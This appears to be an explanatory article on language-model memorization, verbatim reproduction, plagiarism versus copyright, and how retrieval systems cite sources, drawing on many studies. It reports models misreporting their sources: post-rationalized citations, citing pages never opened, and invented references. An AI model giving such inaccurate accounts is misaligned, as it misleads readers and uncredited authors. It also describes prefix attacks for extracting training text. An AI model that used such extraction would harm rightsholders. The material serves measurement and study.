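# Training Language Models to Attribute Sources and Disclose Verbatim Reproduction

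## What attribution and disclosure of copying mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it, and it learns to do this mostly from other people's writing. *Attribution* means naming the document from which a passage, fact or idea in the model's output comes. *Disclosure* means telling the reader that a passage repeats an existing text. Either can occur without the other. An answer can link to a web page without indicating that the sentence before the link is copied from it, or put quotation marks around a line without naming the author.

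### How a model writes, and the two routes

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) uses the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to explain how language models generate text. Someone who reads "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" can guess that "foolishness" comes next, either by remembering Dickens or by noticing that an opposite of "wisdom" would fit. For a language model to make this kind of prediction, software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

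The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the developer's software goes through a huge collection of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The aim is a general model of language, but raising the probability of the actual next token also teaches the model to repeat some passages. *Memorization* means that the weights store specific training text in a form the model can reproduce.

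After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and the next token depends only on those weights and the text in the model's input. The input consists of the question, the answer so far, and any documents that the user or a search system has added. (Finding documents at answering time and adding them to the input is called *retrieval*.) Someone else's words can therefore reach an answer through the weights or the input, and often through both, as when a user types half of a famous sentence and the model finishes it.

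Output is much easier to trace to the input than to the weights. The input contains a finite list of documents, and the system can record where each one came from, while the weights contain no such list. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on linking model output to evidence and counted 126 approaches that work from supplied text and 25 that work from the weights. They attribute the gap to technical difficulty and poor scalability.

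### From verbatim copy to borrowed idea

Reuse comes in degrees, and Dickens's opening will do to illustrate them.

| Degree of reuse | What survives from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction | Every word, beyond a stated length | The whole opening sentence, unaltered |
| Near-verbatim reproduction | A long stretch, with small changes | The whole opening sentence with "era" for "age" |
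| Paraphrase | The content, in new words | "The period was splendid and dreadful, wise and silly" |
| Borrowed idea | A thought or device | A novel that opens by describing its decade in paired opposites |

The stated length matters because any two English texts share short strings. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a training passage as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32. "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" is too short to meet that standard, though most readers would recognize the quotation.

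Paraphrase also has a reasonably exact definition. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, require a paraphrase to keep the truth conditions of its source, meaning that it is true in exactly the cases where the source is. There is no such test for borrowed ideas, which is a large part of why they are hard to detect.

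### Four questions about one sentence

People who ask whether a model "copied" or "cited properly" may be asking any of four questions: whether the output matches a document, whether the document supports the claim, whether the document caused the output, or whether credit is owed. These questions can have different answers for the same output.

One sentence is Dickens's opening line, and the other is invented: "The Harrow Lane ferry stopped running in 1911, when the second flood took the landing stage." Suppose the invented sentence appears on only one web page, written by a local historian.

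Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences in the published training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. Twelve famous lines, from Dickens and Tolstoy among others, had a median of 1,192 copies. Sentences from the middle of six classic novels typically had only tens. One from *Moby Dick* had about a hundred, and one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had five. These counts are minimums because an exact search misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a stray line break.

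**Does the output match a document?** Worledge and colleagues write this as a function of a passage *z* and a source *s* that equals 1 if *z* occurs word for word in *s* and 0 otherwise. For the Dickens line, the function equals 1 for more than a thousand documents, so a match shows that the line is not new but does not single out any one of them. For the ferry sentence, it equals 1 for one document, so a search that finds that page has very probably found the source.

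Matching text was very probably copied, but it can also arise without copying. Prashanth and colleagues note that a model can complete a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list, from the pattern alone, and so reproduce a sequence that never appeared in its training data. People can also write matching text by coincidence. Nik Khah changed a word or so in each of twelve famous lines to make sentences that should not have existed before, but two of them were already in the training text.

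**Does the document support the claim?** A document supports a claim if the claim follows from what the document states. This relation between a cited document and the sentence it is attached to is called *citation support*, and it is what people usually check about a model's footnotes. Suppose an answer says that a Dickens novel opens with the famous line. A page of wedding toasts that prints the line without naming its author matches the wording exactly but doesn't support the claim. If an answer repeats the ferry sentence but changes 1911 to 1912, it reproduces the page almost verbatim, yet the page contradicts it. Citation support doesn't depend on the model because, as Worledge and colleagues note, the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

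**Did the document cause the output?** A counterfactual test answers this by removing the document and checking whether the output changes. This takes little compute when the document is in the input. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove a piece of supplied information and sample the model's answer four more times. When the original answer agreed with the information, they count the information as influential if at most one of the new answers also agrees, and as not influential if three or four do. They don't score an even split. The test distinguishes answers that depend on the information from answers that merely agree with it, which readers can't tell apart from the text alone.

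*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about citations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A retrieved document gives Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites it. The model may have relied on the document, or it may have been going to write "Berlin" regardless and added a document that agreed, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The second case is a *post-rationalized citation*. The document supports the answer, but the citation lacks *citation faithfulness*, which requires that the model actually relied on the document it cites.

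For a document the model learned from in training, the same test means retraining the model without it. Nobody does that for each document behind a large model, so researchers estimate the result. Even perfect estimates would be misleading for the famous line. It appears on about a thousand pages, and the model would still write it if any one of them were removed from training. Each page therefore scores close to zero as a cause, though together the pages are the reason the model can recite the line.

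The ferry page, by contrast, is the only place the model could have learned the sentence if it produced it from its weights, so removing the page from the training data should stop the model from reproducing it. But a model is much less likely to have retained something it saw once. Nik Khah compared two model families trained on different text to test whether the family trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it better. At ordinary copy counts the effect was very weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation. The effect became strong only above roughly a thousand copies, and sentences copied that often are famous, so the comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. This may change somewhat with model size. Prashanth and colleagues found that text which was neither heavily duplicated nor predictable made up 4.49% of what a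 70-million-parameter model had memorized, and 11.34% for a model with 12 billion parameters.

**Is credit owed?** The answer depends on readers' norms, so measurement can't settle it. A headline writer who plays on Dickens expects readers to get the reference, and few would demand a footnote. But when a sentence that a historian based on her own archival work is copied without attribution, readers will think someone else wrote it. People dispute how far duties to give credit extend, especially for ideas. Frye, in *Aspirational Attribution*, would make all crediting voluntary.

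### Plagiarism and copyright infringement

Failing to credit a source is a different wrong from copying it without a license. The Code of Federal Regulations (*Plagiarism*, 2024) defines plagiarism in research funded by the US Public Health Service as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words "without giving appropriate credit". The definition includes verbatim or nearly verbatim copying of sentences and paragraphs that "materially misleads the reader" about who contributed what, but excludes stock phrases for commonly used methods. The Office of Research Integrity (2025), which administers the rule, applies this version to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 on.

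Copyright infringement under US law has other requirements. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the material is original expression that the law protects, someone has copied it, and no exception such as fair use applies. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts or works in the public domain.

A student who hands in a page of *A Tale of Two Cities* as her own commits plagiarism but not copyright infringement, since the novel is in the public domain. A website that posts the whole of a recent bestseller without a licence very likely infringes copyright, even if it credits the novelist at the top of every page. Disclosing the source would have prevented the student's plagiarism, but it doesn't give the website permission to copy the book.

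Plagiarism and copyright infringement also cover different kinds of reuse. The federal definition of plagiarism covers ideas as well as wording, while the scope of copyright protection depends on the work. Haviv and colleagues describe a news report that mainly conveys facts as having "thin" protection, which covers only literal or near-identical copying, and a novel with developed characters as having "thick" protection, which can cover even a thorough rewording. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of methods for stopping models from reproducing protected text, accordingly treats paraphrase as a possible copyright risk alongside verbatim output.

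People disagree about whether memorization is itself a kind of copying. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers", while other commenters pointed to outputs nearly identical to the training text. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court accepted the view that the model is a copy. Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a book from a model does not show copying, because the experiments often start by feeding the model passages from that book, whereas a PDF opens in standard software. The dispute affects who is liable, but it matters little to a reader who wants to know where a paragraph came from.

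If Lemley and Ouellette (2025) are right in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, that reader's problem is mostly about credit. They think plagiarism should be handled through academic sanctions, not in court. In their view, generative AI seldom copies protected expression but is "quite bad at identifying the source of" the ideas it draws on. They add that disclosing the use of AI is unlikely to satisfy the people whose ideas it returned.

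### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Any method that flags copied passages can miss some and flag others that weren't copied. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 sentences in a set of answers are copied, and a detector flags 60 sentences, 40 of them correctly, it misses 10 copied sentences and wrongly flags 20 others.

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 60, or 67%.
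- *Recall* is the share of copied sentences that the detector catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of original sentences that it wrongly flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%.

If only 5 of 1,000 sentences are copied, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 21 of the other 995. Its precision drops to 16% only because copying is rarer. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing how much of the test text was copied.

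Recall is misleading on its own, because a tool that flags everything has perfect recall. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-5 mini, which credited a user's suggestion in 71% of cases where the suggestion had determined its answer and in 65% of cases where it had not.

Citation precision is usually the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of sentences that have such support. Worledge and colleagues call this recall *coverage*. They use "attribution recall" for a stricter measure, the share of documents the system names out of all those it could rightly name. The ferry sentence has only one such page, while the Dickens line has more than a thousand. Naming all of them hardly matters to a reader checking a quotation, but it would matter a good deal to anyone trying to divide payment among sources.

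### The methods

Engineers have tried several ways to provide attribution and disclosure. A system can retrieve documents and have the model cite them, or developers can train the model to cite or quote what it learned without searching. *Corpus matching* searches the training text for word sequences that also occur in the output. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training document changed the probability of that output. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern added to text so that a later test can establish where the text came from. A *self-report* is the model's statement about how it produced its answer, which developers can train it to give.

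## How often language models reproduce existing text

Language models repeat short strings of existing text very often but rarely repeat long ones. The amount of copying to disclose therefore depends on the minimum length that counts as copying, as well as on what the user asks for and how they ask.

### Measures and thresholds

Researchers measure reproduction by searching a body of existing text for strings that also occur in a model's output. They usually report one or more of these figures:

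- The *longest matching span* is the length of the longest such string in an output.
- The *overlap rate* is the share of the output that lies inside matching strings of at least some minimum length.
- The *full-match ratio* is the share of outputs that occur whole inside an existing document.
- *Near-verbatim recall* allows for small changes. Software joins matching blocks of words that only a small gap separates, drops blocks that are still short, and computes what share of the output's words the remaining blocks contain.

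The choice of minimum length can decide the result. Suppose a model writes this about the invented Harrow Lane ferry:

> By the end of the day, the village had lost its only crossing. The Harrow Lane ferry stopped running in 1911, when the second flood took the landing stage, and nobody replaced it.

Suppose also that the output has 33 words and a search finds two matches in it. One is the first six words, which occur on many pages, and the other is the 16 words from the local historian's page.

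| Shortest match that counts | What counts | Share of the output's words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | The opening phrase and the historian's sentence | 67% |
| 50 characters | The historian's sentence | 48% |
| 50 tokens | Nothing | 0% |

The lowest threshold counts a stock phrase as copying, and the highest misses a whole sentence of someone's research. Fifty tokens is nonetheless the standard minimum in research on extracting training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, equates this to roughly 37 words and defends it by arguing that shorter matches may be coincidence. That minimum is sensible for proving that a model memorized something, but a historian who wants credit for one sentence needs a lower threshold.

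Small edits also affect the measured overlap. If the model writes 1912 instead of 1911, the copied sentence splits into two matches, each shorter than 50 characters, and the overlap rate at that threshold falls from 48% to zero. Near-verbatim recall would join the two matches and still count nearly half of the output as copied.

### Ordinary requests to chat models

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 2024 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Rwanda. The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers compared the responses with 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022. They counted matches of at least 50 characters and discounted any words the prompt had supplied.

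The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The true rates are probably higher, since the models had also trained on newer and private text that the search didn't cover. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

Models' expository writing, which explains or informs, had 3 to 10 times as much overlap with existing text as their creative writing. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories that models wrote for prompts from a Reddit writing forum had no 50-character match. News articles about events from before a model's training cutoff had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from memorization and not just from the limited number of ways to explain a subject.

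People given the same tasks copied less. Aerni and colleagues collected human stories, explanations and film reviews that had appeared online after the models' cutoffs. The median human text had no 50-character match in any of the three groups, while medians for the models were as high as 7.5%. The human film reviews had an average overlap above 7% despite a median of zero, because a few reviewers plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped existing text by 80% or more, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 repeated reviews from other sites.

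Long matches were much rarer than one might expect from the averages. Almost every output contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5% contained a 100-character match, which is about the length of a sentence. About 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match. For instance, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. For six of the nine models, the longest match contained code, even though none of the requests were explicitly coding tasks.

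Some of the matches were quotations from news interviews or films. The models credited some of these quotations correctly, credited others to the wrong source, and gave no source for others.

Telling a model not to copy existing text reduces how much it reproduces. The overlap rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%, and the rates for GPT and Claude models fell by at least 3 percentage points. Even with the instruction, models occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, so a user can't assume that any particular answer is free of copied text.

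### Searching the full training text

Web text is an imperfect stand-in for training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided this problem by testing three models whose developers had published the training text. The 7-billion-parameter Comma was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, two-thirds of it on the Danish collection Dynaword and one-third on Common Pile. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was trained on Dolma 3, which consists mostly of web pages. All three are *base models*, which continue text and have not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

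The PropMe framework compares what a model reproduces under a *prefix attack* with what it reproduces when no one is trying to make it copy. In a prefix attack, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a training document and continues from there. People have deliberately extracted long passages of copyrighted books from deployed models, but these results don't show how often a user would receive copied text by accident.

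PropMe therefore has four other settings. In the first, the model gets no prompt, only the marker that opens a document. In the second, it gets a single common word, such as "The". The third uses everyday sentences that volunteers wrote for a public collection, and the fourth uses sentences from sources outside the training data but similar to it. Barmina and colleagues removed every sentence that appeared in full in the training text, so that none of these prompts would become a prefix attack.

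In each setting, each model wrote 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens. The SimpleTrace tool then looked up every continuation in an index of the full training text and retrieved up to ten documents for each matching string it kept. The table gives the share of continuations with an exact match of at least 50 tokens, excluding loops such as "I'm sorry" repeated many times.

| Model and text searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Sentence similar to training text | Start of a training document |
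|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Prefixes led to a long match in about one in ten continuations, and everyday sentences in fewer than one in a hundred. Near-verbatim recall was also 4 to 57 times higher for prefixes than for everyday sentences or sentences similar to the training text. The similar sentences led to more long matches than the everyday ones in every row, so a user who writes about a well-covered subject in its usual style runs a somewhat greater risk of a long match.

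More surprisingly, the first column shows that models with no prompt at all often copied as much as they did under attack, and OLMo 3 copied far more. DFM Decoder was the exception because it mostly writes Danish when unprompted, so it rarely repeats English text. Prompting it with one English word raised its near-verbatim recall on Common Pile to the level measured with prefixes.

Most of this unprompted copying was boilerplate. Among the longest matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected, about half of Comma's were licenses or code, and 72 of OLMo 3's 100 were code. In Danish, DFM Decoder produced sale and probate notices in the style of 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. When the researchers removed everything that looked like code, OLMo 3's unprompted rate dropped from 41.4% to 8.7%, still above the 6.3% for prefixes. Few readers would want a credit line for a standard software license,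 so disclosure matters less than the raw rates suggest.

Comma also reproduced rare text. In 6.6% of its unprompted continuations and 5.1% of those under the prefix attack, the longest match began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the training collection. However, Comma trained on each passage about four times on average, because its training covered 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion.

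Models can also copy from a document other than the one the prompt suggests. In prefix attacks, models continued the document the prefix came from for 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of their long matches came from other documents, so a check against only the prefix's source would have missed them.

Repeated requests increase the risk of reproducing existing text. For between 3.3% and 7.2% of the everyday sentences, at least one of the ten continuations contained a long match.

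These rates don't apply directly to chat assistants. Later training could make a model copy more or less, and Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts that mention a title or an author without quoting the work, which users often write. Aerni and colleagues tested realistic requests to chat models but could search for matches only in a substitute for the training text. Researchers can't search a commercial model's actual training text unless its developer gives them access.

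The training text itself probably affects the reproduction rate too. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model on instructions, worked problems and other material chosen to respect data rights. Prefix attacks on data with possible copyright risk and on other low-risk datasets produced exact matches of 50 tokens or more for at most 0.015% of training documents. This is a very low rate for a model that went through its data several times, though it isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table above, which count continuations rather than documents.

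### The propensity score

PropMe also condenses each comparison into one number. Let *p* be the value of some measure in an ordinary setting and *c* its value under the prefix attack. The propensity score is

*p* / (*p* + *c*)

and it is 0 if both values are 0. A score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally in both settings, and a higher score means that it copies more when nobody is trying to make it. For long matches, OLMo 3 without a prompt scores 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. With everyday sentences it scores about 0.08.

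The score is easy to misread because it is a ratio and doesn't show how often a model copies. A model that copies in 1% of ordinary outputs and 2% of attacks gets the same score as one that copies in 20% and 40%. A score of 0 can mean that the model never copied or that it copied only under attack. Barmina and colleagues therefore report both underlying values with every score.

Scores built from rare events are also unstable. If *p* is 0.002 and *c* is 0.004, the score is 0.33, and raising *p* by 0.001 lifts it to 0.43. If both values are ten times larger, the same increase lifts it only to 0.34. Full matches are rare enough for this to matter, and short ones can also distort the comparison. When DFM Decoder's outputs were searched against Common Pile, the full-match ratio was higher after everyday sentences than after training prefixes, with a score of 0.61. This happened because the model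 sometimes wrote very short outputs, such as "Thank you!", that occur somewhere in the training text. Counting only full matches of at least 50 tokens brought the score down to 0.

A low score is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't rule out that a model readily reproduces a particular rightsholder's book or article. Barmina and colleagues warn against using the score as evidence of legal compliance.

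### Fiction from newer models

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI fiction, provides figures for more recent commercial systems from a side check. The study used a model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five newer models. To test whether these models were reciting the stories behind the prompts, it compared each generated story with its human original.

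One test flagged a pair if it shared a run of 13 words beyond what random pairings of stories shared. It flagged 1.17% of stories from Gemini 3 Flash, around 0.6% from each of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.43% from Kimi K2.5. A stricter test for near-verbatim overlap, which required a common span of at least 30 tokens, among other things, flagged between 0.07% and 0.32%. The strongest cases mostly involved often-reprinted classics, including *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *Heart of Darkness*.

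These results indicate that the models seldom recite a published story when given a description of its plot. They do not establish that newer models copy a tenth as much as those of 2024. Russell and colleagues compared each generated story with a single text, so they would have missed copying from any other book. Fiction also had the least overlap of any kind of writing in the earlier study. On the other hand, every prompt described the plot of an existing story, which makes a model more likely to recite that story than most requests for fiction would.

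### Matches without memorization

Shorter matches are more likely to have a cause other than memorization. Aerni and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus produced the 50-character string "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which occurs on only a handful of web pages. A Llama model produced "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Both strings count equally towards the overlap rate, but only the first suggests a source that someone might want to know about.

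Whole sentences can be just as commonplace. Of the 2,000 everyday English sentences that Barmina and colleagues started with, 826 occurred in Dolma 3. Some may be there because the volunteers' collection they came from is on the web, but many everyday sentences are ones that people often write.

Running the same test on text that the model can't have seen gives an estimate of the role of chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words. For the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, where any success is a false positive. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was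 therefore just good prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% reflects a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

The prompt can also cause false alarms. If a user types the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks the model to repeat it, the output will match the novel whether or not the model has memorized that line. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that a chat version of OLMo 2 repeats unfamiliar passages on request as reliably as passages from its training data.

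Subtler prompts can also make a model produce text it hasn't memorized. In an earlier method, researchers counted a quotation as memorized if they could find a prompt shorter than the quotation that made the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Wayne Gretzky's line about missing "100% of the shots you don't take" from Llama 2. They then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

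Cooper raises both problems in criticizing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper whose main result is that some models, after extra training on novels, reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The experiment gave each model detailed summaries of short excerpts, collected 100 outputs per summary, and counted every run of five words that also occurred anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, totaling about 100 times the book's length, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" has many chances to match. The summaries used as prompts also follow the order of the original and often contain its exact phrases. The measure subtracts five-word runs that occur in the prompt, but Cooper still sees a risk that the prompts leak the text they are meant to extract.

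Cooper objects that, without a control on books the models weren't trained on, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorization. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, some of which are hundreds of consecutive words long, as genuine reproduction.

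## How models cite documents found by search

A system that searches before it answers can link to the documents it found, and most of the links work. A much more common problem than a broken link is a linked page that doesn't support the claim.

### From question to cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) described a simple version of the procedure and introduced a benchmark for it called ALCE.

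1. **Form a query.** The basic method searches for the user's question as written.
2. **Retrieve passages.** A search program ranks 100-word passages, 21 million of them for questions about Wikipedia, and returns the best 100.
3. **Number them.** The system puts the top five into the model's input, each with a number and a title.
4. **Write the answer.** The instructions tell the model to put the numbers of the supporting passages after each sentence, and two worked examples show it how.
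5. **Check it.** The system can sample four answers and keep the one whose citations another model judges to give the best support.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the last step raised citation recall (the share of supported sentences) from 73.6% to 84.8% for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. But checking can't make up for a poor search, and the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers that ASQA's questions call for.

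Today's assistants write their own queries and often search several times. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The models condensed long requests into queries that rarely exceeded 15 words. The median number of queries per request ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Later queries added dates, places and names, some of them from earlier results. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 web addresses per request, of which it cited 13%, while DeepSeek's returned about 14, of which it cited 34%.

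A model can cite a page without opening it, because search tools return a short excerpt with each address. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked the logs of two models writing research reports. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. Luna's excerpts had a median length of 585 characters, so they usually left out any qualification further down the page.

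### Citing while writing, citing afterwards, and quotation by pointer

The model in the procedure above cites while it writes, but a system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. Of the 126 approaches that Schreieder and colleagues classified as working from supplied text, 58% retrieve documents before writing and 18% retrieve them after.

Gao and colleagues tested the second order by having ChatGPT answer ASQA's questions from memory. A program then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as those written from retrieved passages (38.3% versus 40.4%), but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. All of these citations were post-rationalized, because ChatGPT wrote the sentences before the search. The next section discusses this problem.

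Most of that drop probably came from writing without documents rather than from adding the citations late. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a large model wrote answers from retrieved passages, and a much smaller model trained for the purpose then added citations to them. On answers by Llama 3.1 70B, the small model's citations had a recall of 54.8% and a precision of 65.9%, while Llama's own citations had a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%. Late citation left more sentences unsupported in this test, but a larger share of the citations it added were correct.

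Either way, the model writes the whole answer, including any quotations, so it can misquote a document. *Quotation by pointer* prevents this by having the model indicate where a passage is and letting ordinary software copy it. When Anthropic introduced its version, it explained that software first splits each document into sentences. The model then writes its citations in a standard format, which Anthropic's software turns into the cited text and its position in the document. Because the software extracts the text, Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, guarantees that every pointer is valid.

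Suppose the invented ferry sentence opens the historian's page. The software would return characters 0 to 92 of that page, exactly as the historian typed them. If the model's own sentence gave the year as 1912, the quotation beside it would still read 1911, so an attentive reader could spot the mistake. The developer Simon Willison notes that Matt Yeung had earlier described the same pattern, calling it "deterministic quoting".

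An older method lets the model write the quotation but restricts which tokens it can choose. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that writes a special marker before it quotes. Software then blocks every token that would produce a string not found in the source documents, until the quotation ends.

Both methods guarantee exact wording, but they don't guarantee that the reader gets the context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a system that answered only in quotations. When asked what happened to the fourth member of Destiny's Child, it strung together lines from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson, starting with "I never left Destiny's Child". The system never identified the speaker, so a reader would not know who "I" was.

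### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE computes both measures from a single test, in which a separate model judges whether a sentence follows from a passage.

- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, support it. Otherwise its recall is 0. *Citation recall* is the average over sentences.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. *Citation precision* is the average over citations.

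Here is an invented three-sentence answer with one missing citation and one irrelevant one.

| Sentence | Passages cited | What they contain | Recall of the sentence | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Lane ferry closed in 1911 after a flood. | A and B | A gives the year and the flood; B describes the riverbank | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Its last ferryman was Thomas Pell. | None | – | 0 | – |
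| It charged a penny, half the fare at Stokely. | C and D | C gives the Harrow Lane fare; D gives the Stokely fare | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |

Two of the three sentences have support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the four citations are relevant, so citation precision is 75%. Neither C nor D supports the comparison alone, but together they do, so both are relevant.

The precision rule can be harsh. If passage A gave the year as 1912, the first sentence would lose its recall, and A and B would both score 0 for precision. If B confirmed the year without mentioning the flood, it would still count as irrelevant because A is sufficient, even though a reader might want a second source for the date.

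### Kinds of citation error

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | An article about the ferry that nobody wrote | Look for the title or open the link |
| Real reference with wrong details | The historian's page under someone else's name | Compare each detail with a catalog |
| Real document that doesn't support the claim | The historian's page, cited for a fare it doesn't mention | Read the document |
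| Copy cited instead of the original | A website that reposted the historian's page | Look for earlier versions |
| Cited wording not marked as a quotation | The historian's sentence with a link but no quotation marks | Compare the answer with the document |

Researchers have measured the first three much more than the last two, and software can check the first most easily.

### Invented references and wrong details

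Models invent references most often when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web access and found that they fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of references. Among the five models from 2026, fabricated references made up 35.3% of responses, and only 31.8% of responses had every detail right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it answered only about half the time.

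When the cited paper existed, the journal and year were usually right. The author list often had the same error, a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. A reader can still find the paper from such a reference, but most of its authors go uncredited.

Models invent links less often when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested links from ten somewhat older systems, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 research queries. The researchers counted a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had a saved copy of the page, and as invented if it had none. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were counted as invented. A link to a real page that the archive had never saved would count as invented, though the researchers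 consider their estimates conservative overall.

For four OpenAI models, every dead link was invented rather than stale, which suggests that the models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results. The Claude models had more stale links than invented ones, as one would expect if the links came from a search index that is partly out of date.

Two of the ten systems were *deep research agents*, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The difference is entirely due to Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search.

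In 2026, Amani and colleagues used a similar classification and found lower rates. They found that 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented, both in the donated conversations and in tests of more recent models. But their users asked everyday questions, while Rao and colleagues used research tasks that call for many more sources.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that opens each link and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, so the models could replace them before answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano did worse. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

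Invented references still reach published work because authors use models without search or don't check the output. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. The researchers looked for each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches miss some real references because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline. They attributed the rise above it to invention.

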